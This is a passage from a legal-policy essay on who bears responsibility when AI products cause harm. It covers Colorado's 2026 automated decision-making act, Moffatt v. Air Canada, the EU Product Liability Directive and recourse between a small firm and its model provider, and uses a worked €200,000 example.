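| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes | Yes, on request |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If technically feasible | As far as commercially reasonable |
| Report of discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | Yes | No |
| Records kept for three years | Impact assessments | No | Whatever is needed to show compliance |

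Colorado no longer exempts small deployers, but it has also dropped the three duties the exemption covered. The Denver landlord is little worse off, apart from having to keep records.

The developer still has to give deployers a shorter set of documents covering intended and known harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations, instructions for use and human review, and whatever deployers need for their notices to consumers. It has to describe the training data only "to the extent known", which solves the twelve-person firm's problem of documenting data it has never seen.

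The developer no longer has to explain how it evaluated the system, or disclose risks it does not know of but could reasonably foresee. These omissions are harder to justify, because a firm can test for bias on its own. As under Article 25 of the AI Act, a firm has to tell its customers about a gap it finds, so it can avoid disclosure by never running the test.

The new act is more demanding about updates. A developer must notify each deployer, within a reasonable time, of any change to the software, model parameters or default settings that it knows or should know is likely to materially affect the results. The twelve-person firm would therefore have to tell the landlord when it moves to a new model version. If the model's maker changed something without announcing it, the firm could say it did not know, but it would find it harder to argue that it could not have known if it had never rerun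 its tests.

The human review requirement may be harder to meet. The reviewer must have enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output", but does not need the weights or source code. An employer whose tool scores CVs by a written rule can easily provide this information. A landlord whose tool relies on a closed model's unexplained score might claim that proper review is not commercially reasonable, and the attorney general will have to settle in the rules whether that excuse is valid.

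### Does the model's maker owe anything now?

The 2026 definition of a developer includes a company that makes a component "designed, marketed, intended" or contracted for use in a covered tool, but excludes a company that has no actual knowledge that its component is used in such a tool. A model company that advertises its model for ranking job applicants could be a developer. A company that sells general access to its model to the public probably is not a developer, at least until a customer tells it about a hiring tool that uses the model.

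Even a model company that counts as a developer may owe the twelve-person firm nothing, because the new act requires developers to give documents to deployers and no longer includes the words "or other developer". The landlord might have a claim, but the firm, which has to write the instructions and warnings, would still depend on what the model company publishes or agrees to supply.

The rules might change this. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, reports that the August draft extended obligations to "midstream developers", presumably companies between a model's maker and the deployer. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026), the attorney general's office also asked how to divide responsibilities when deployers rely on outside vendors' tools, and whether to specify what developers must disclose about known limitations. Extra duties for midstream firms would help the landlord,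 but would help the twelve-person firm only if the model's maker also had to give it information.

### Who wanted the changes

Companies had warned since 2024 that the first act would drive business away. Technology leaders told legislators that entrepreneurs might start or expand AI firms in other states, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) reports that many in the industry expected technology companies to avoid Colorado. The state never enforced the act, so this prediction remains untested. Rodriguez later called his first law "pretty aggressive", CBS News (2026) reported when Polis signed the second.

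Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that a bipartisan committee recommended the changes in the new law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) records that business groups and consumer groups were each split at a Senate hearing on 5 May. The Colorado Technology Association, the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition supported the bill, while the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Reports and the worker advocacy group Towards Justice wanted amendments.

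The sponsors argued that people refused a home or a job deserve to know the criteria and to correct mistakes, and that the law should not be onerous for business (Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026)). The act lets people correct mistakes, but it dropped the duty to state the principal reasons for a decision, and a description of the tool's "role" need not include the criteria it applied.

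The dispute then moved to the attorney general's rules. Crenshaw (2026) wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of all sizes. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date their duties begin, or for a grace period or staged dates. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this does not bind later decisions and gives companies nothing definite to plan with. He also asked for an estimate of compliance costs.

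Small firms have the strongest case for more time, because they cannot assign a team to rules that arrive in December. The case is weaker for the basic documents, which the act has listed since May. The act also gives a company 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks correction is possible, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Mass enforcement is unlikely because the legislature gave the department $46,190 for the new act in fiscal year 2026–27, assuming it needed 0.4 of a full-time post.

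Consumer groups, by contrast, wanted stronger rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, asked for them in October with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing.

The official summary lists no witness on 5 May as speaking for an individual small AI company, though trade associations may have represented some. Small firms that build on a large company's model benefit if that company has to document the model for them, but this requirement gives the large company more work and legal risk. A trade association that represents both will find it easier to campaign for fewer duties overall than for moving duties to the model's maker.

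### Excused, helped or held to the same standard

The EU holds a small provider of a high-risk system to the same basic requirements as a large one, but allows it simpler forms and lower maximum fines. Colorado's 2024 act excused small deployers from its most laborious duties but gave small developers no relief. The 2026 act does not distinguish by size, and its requirements are light enough for a small firm to meet mostly by itself.

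The new Colorado standard is the easiest of the three for the twelve-person firm to meet. But lawmakers could have extended the old exemption to small developers and still required impact assessments from large employers, which can afford them. Under the new act, a company that screens 50,000 applicants a year has no more duty to assess its tool for discrimination than a landlord hiring one bookkeeper.

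## Who pays when the product causes harm

A firm can meet all its duties under the AI Act or Colorado's law and still have to compensate someone its product has harmed. How much of that money it can recover from the model provider depends largely on their contract.

### An airline and its chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue, but it linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction a few days later. Air Canada refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

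In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, to a customer who had received wrong information from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found the airline responsible for the chatbot's answers because the chatbot was part of its website. Another page on the site had the correct information, but the tribunal found that customers do not have to check one part of a website against another.

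The claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but it did not discuss how much testing would have been enough. Air Canada had told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the ruling as a small step from older cases about pre-programmed tools.

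The decision does not mention who built the chatbot. If the twelve-person firm had supplied it, Air Canada would have had to pay Moffatt and could then have tried to recover the money under its contract with the firm. The firm could have found the fault without seeing inside any model, by asking the chatbot about each fare rule and comparing the answers with the website.

The unpredictability of a language model's output may not excuse a firm whose product causes harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for AI agents, the legal question is whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen, and that published incidents have made unpredictable behaviour a foreseeable risk. The paper also cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which an American court in July 2024 allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling software to screen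 job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. A firm that sells a CV-ranking tool may therefore face claims from applicants as well as from its customers.

### Liability without fault

From 9 December 2026, an injured person in the EU should not have to show that a software maker was careless. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they took every reasonable precaution. It counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, and counts a provider of an AI system under the AI Act as a manufacturer. The twelve-person firm is therefore the manufacturer of its repair-letter software.

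The directive covers only people, not companies, and only some kinds of damage.

| Harm | Does the directive cover it if the product was defective? |
|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide poisons a tenant after the software rates her letter too low | Yes |
| A child gets burned after a toy explains how to light matches | Yes |
| An app deletes someone's private photographs | Yes, unless the person can restore them at no cost |
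| The software deletes a landlord's business records | No |
| An employer rejects an applicant because the software marked down a Turkish name | No |
| A passenger pays too much after a chatbot gives wrong advice | No |

Moffatt would have had no claim under these rules, because the only loss was money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same gap for AI agents that act on a customer's behalf. A firm that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even when it is not at fault, but this liability does not cover lost money. JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its agent causes.

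In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian who builds his own software, argues that the directive matters more than the AI Act to small businesses like his. This is plausible for a product that can hurt someone but is not high-risk, such as the repair-letter software. It is less convincing for a CV-ranking tool, which is subject to heavy duties under the AI Act and is unlikely to cause the kinds of damage the directive covers.

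A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people can be expected to use and misuse it, and what its intended users need. Kumma, the talking bear, would have to be safe for children who ask it where to find matches. Warnings cannot make an unsafe product safe, so a note that "AI can make mistakes" would not protect the maker. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

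The preamble also excludes "information" from the meaning of a product, so a chatbot maker could argue in its defence that its software worked and only the text was wrong, as in a badly researched e-book. This argument looks weak for software whose rating determines when a plumber comes. It is stronger for a chatbot that gives general advice. Courts will have to decide which software the exclusion covers.

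### When the faulty part belongs to someone else

A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by defective components that it built into its product or allowed others to connect to it. Components include digital services that the product cannot work without, and a model reached through an interface seems to be one. A twelve-person firm that builds on such a model would therefore have to pay for harm caused by a fault in the model, as if the fault were its own.

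The maker of a defective component is liable too, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. If the component's maker is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. But the model provider escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the firm's product or from instructions the firm gave the provider. The provider could argue that its model reads German well enough for most purposes and that the firm alone decided to let the model rate gas leaks.

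Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. The firm loses this defence if the defect comes from software or a connected service within its control, which under the directive includes a service it agreed to connect. If a fault on the model provider's servers, like those at Anthropic in 2025, led to an injury, the firm would be liable even though it had not made the change and might not have noticed it.

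A firm can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge "accessible" at the time, not what the firm knew, so a small staff or a closed model is no excuse. A harder case is a defect that the model provider found in an internal test and kept secret. The firm could argue that this knowledge was not accessible. It would lose that argument if an ordinary test through the interface would have revealed the defect, as a test would if the product wrote clumsy letters in German.

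A firm that builds on a free open-source model may have nobody to share the cost with. The directive does not apply to open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

### Evidence and presumptions

The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. A tenant could hardly do this for a language model. One way the directive helps her is by giving her access to evidence. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court can also require the defendant to compile records into a new document. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and can protect trade secrets.

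She also benefits from several presumptions, which the defendant may try to disprove. A court must presume that a product is defective if

- the defendant does not disclose the evidence it was ordered to produce,
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

Once the high-risk duties of the AI Act apply, a firm with a missing log could have to pay damages as well as a fine. In technically complex cases, the court must presume a defect, or its link with the damage, if proving it would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works.

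These rules make sense when the company understands its product, but the twelve-person firm may understand the model little better than the tenant does. It still has to disprove the presumption without the provider's internal tests. The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so the firm would need another legal basis to get those tests. If the tenant also sues the model provider, the court can order the provider to disclose its own evidence.

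The firm should keep its records for a long time, because the provider will probably have retired the model before an injured person's right to sue ends. She has three years to sue after she learns, or should have learnt, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Her right normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### Which countries are ready

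Member states have to turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany has since finished too. Januschewsky reports that its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. The law is Germany's first comprehensive reform of product liability since 1989, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

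Januschewsky found on 4 December that an Austrian ministry draft to implement the directive had gone through consultation, but the government had not yet sent parliament a bill. A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so until Austria passes a law, a tenant in Graz would have to rely on its 1988 act. Courts should interpret that act in line with the directive where they can, but whether software counted as a product was disputed under the old law.

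National laws should be nearly identical because the directive forbids both stricter and weaker rules on most points, but Reed Smith found some differences. Finland does not let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany does for most products. Finland and Sweden also proposed wording that may help claimants benefit from the presumptions in complex cases.

The old rules continue to apply to products that were on the market before 9 December. But if a software update substantially changes one of these products, the directive treats it as newly placed on the market, and the new rules apply. Replacing the model could be such a change if it increased the danger and altered the product's performance in a way the firm had not foreseen in its first risk assessment.

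### The shield for small suppliers

After paying the injured person, a company can try to recover some of the money from others that are liable for the same damage. This is called recourse, and the directive mostly leaves it to national law. It has one special rule, meant to encourage innovation by small software companies. A manufacturer that builds a supplier's software into its product and agrees by contract not to seek recourse against the supplier is bound by that agreement if the supplier had fewer than 50 staff and met the other limits for a small enterprise when it put the software on the market.

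The rule would protect the twelve-person firm if it sold its letter-rating software as a component to a large maker of property-management systems. The larger company could promise not to pass claims on to the firm, but an injured tenant could still sue the firm directly.

The rule does not help a firm that builds a large company's model into its own product. The directive does not guarantee a small manufacturer any recourse against a large supplier. It bans contract terms that limit liability towards the injured person, but not terms that limit liability between companies. One could argue that by expressly allowing small suppliers to obtain a waiver, the legislators meant to deny it to large ones, but this is uncertain because the directive leaves other questions of recourse to national law. National rules on unfair standard terms or gross negligence may help the firm, but they differ between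 countries, and the contract may choose another country's law.

The directive recognises that a small software company may be unable to bear a large claim, but protects the company only when it supplies a component. This leaves a gap in the directive's reasoning, because a twelve-person firm that sells the finished product faces equally large claims and has less power to negotiate with its supplier.

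### What the contracts decide

A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* (2025) calls a firm that builds on another company's model the "squeezed middle". The firm's customers demand promises about copyright, privacy and the use of their data, but the model provider may not give it matching promises. If a housing association insisted that the firm cover losses of up to €1 million, and the model provider accepted liability for only a few thousand euros, the firm would have to pay the difference.

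The firm's contract with the model provider affects how much it can recover after an accident. A liability cap limits what one company owes the other, and software suppliers often set it at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. A disclaimer may exclude any promise that the model's answers are correct. An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses from certain claims. If the provider's indemnity covers only copyright claims, it does not apply to a poisoning. The firm may have given the provider a much broader indemnity in return.

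Breaking a provider's ban on certain uses can also weaken a firm's claim against that provider. A toymaker that ignored Google's ban on using Gemini in products for minors would struggle to recover compensation from Google after a child got hurt. OpenAI could likewise cite its rule on unsuitable content against a toymaker whose filters fail. A ban on high-risk use would similarly weaken a claim by a seller of medical or recruitment software. A requirement that the provider announce changes helps the firm, which can point to a missed notice if an unannounced change caused the harm.

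The written agreement that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems covers information and technical help, not who pays when the product causes harm.

### A claim for €200,000

Suppose the twelve-person firm first sells its repair-letter software in January 2027, to a housing association in Germany. A tenant writes "Heizung macht Kopf weh" ("heating makes head hurt"). A gas engineer would suspect carbon monoxide, but the model gives the letter a rating of 1, the least urgent. Nobody comes for nine days. The tenant survives with lasting injuries, and her medical costs, lost income and compensation for pain come to €200,000.

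She can sue the firm as the manufacturer. If her health insurer paid the hospital, it can take over that part of the claim, so the firm may face an opponent with its own lawyers. The housing association may also be liable under ordinary German law for not checking the letter, but this does not reduce what the firm owes her. Her own negligence could reduce it, for example if she had switched off a carbon monoxide alarm.

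The court orders the firm to disclose its test results and its log, which contains the letter and the rating of 1. The firm can argue that human dispatchers also overlook such letters and that nobody is entitled to expect perfection. This would be a serious defence if the firm had measured the error rates of both the dispatchers and the software. But if it never tested letters that describe symptoms instead of faults, it has little evidence. The court finds the software defective, and the firm must pay the full €200,000.

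When the firm then seeks recourse from the model provider, it first has to show that the model was a defective component and that the fault did not lie in the firm's own instructions. The directive gives a right to evidence to people who claim compensation for damage, and it is doubtful whether a company seeking recourse counts as one. The firm's best evidence would be saved tests in which the same model missed the danger in similar letters under several differently worded instructions.

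In this example, the firm succeeds and the court holds the provider responsible for 60% of the damage (€120,000) and the firm for 40% (€80,000). The firm pays the provider €500 a month, or €6,000 a year. The table compares four invented contracts, assuming that their limits apply to recourse and that national law upholds them. It excludes legal costs.

| Contract between the firm and the model provider | Firm's final cost if the tenant sues the firm | Firm's final cost if the tenant sues the provider |
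|---|---|---|
| No limits | €80,000 | €80,000 |
| Each side's liability capped at one year's fees | €194,000 | €6,000 |
| Only the provider's liability capped at one year's fees | €194,000 | €80,000 |
| Provider owes nothing, and the firm must cover all claims about its product | €200,000 | €200,000 |

With a cap for both sides, the company that the tenant sues bears nearly all the cost, even if the other was more at fault. She is more likely to sue the firm, because its name is on the product and she does not have to prove that the model itself was defective. For a firm with yearly sales of €1.2 million, €194,000 is about 16% of that total.

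If the claim bankrupts the firm, the tenant can still sue the model provider for the full amount, but she has to show that the model was defective. If she cannot, she may recover only part of what she is owed. Small firms with little capital therefore put their users at risk as well as themselves. A contract that makes the firm pay for everything gives it a strong reason to test, but does not ensure that it can pay.

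### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The directive would have applied to fault-based claims, including some for harm that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm.

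Without it, people with such claims depend on national law. An applicant whom a CV-ranking tool rejected because of her name would have to use her country's discrimination law, and a passenger like Moffatt would have to use his country's contract or negligence law. Each country decides how much claimants have to prove and what evidence they can get. A small firm that sells in ten countries therefore has to consider ten sets of rules for purely financial harm, although the rules for a burn or a broken leg are nearly the same in all ten.

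The European Parliament debated the gap in October 2026. Socialists and Greens wanted new liability rules, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. The Act lets authorities fine companies but does not give an injured person compensation, so her answer is incomplete. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the Socialist member Brando Benifei also discuss the gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain.

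The comparison with a phone charger works well when one company makes the whole product. If a new law only made it easier to sue the manufacturer, the claims would often reach the twelve-person firm first, even when the fault lay in the model. A law that also limited how far a large supplier could exclude recourse claims from the firms it supplies would help injured people without leaving small firms to pay for faults they could not see or repair.

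### Insurance

Insurance could replace the risk of a rare €200,000 claim with a yearly premium that a small firm can afford. If one firm in 500 faced such a claim each year, the average cost would be €400 per firm, before the insurer's expenses and profit. But insurers have little experience from which to estimate the real rate. A flaw in one popular model could also cause claims against many firms at once, and simultaneous claims are harder to insure than independent ones.

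*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a December notice to German insurance brokers, warns that the new law could leave gaps in businesses' existing insurance. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product, cyber and professional liability policies for exclusions and for cover of psychological injury and lost data. The twelve-person firm should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers bodily injury caused by a wrong output from another company's model. It should also ask about indemnities it has given to customers or to the model provider, because a policy may exclude liability that the firm accepted only by contract.

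A&O Shearman noted in early 2025 that insurers were developing policies for AI but left open whether these would cover the gaps between contracts. The European Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance by December 2030, four years after the new rules start to apply.
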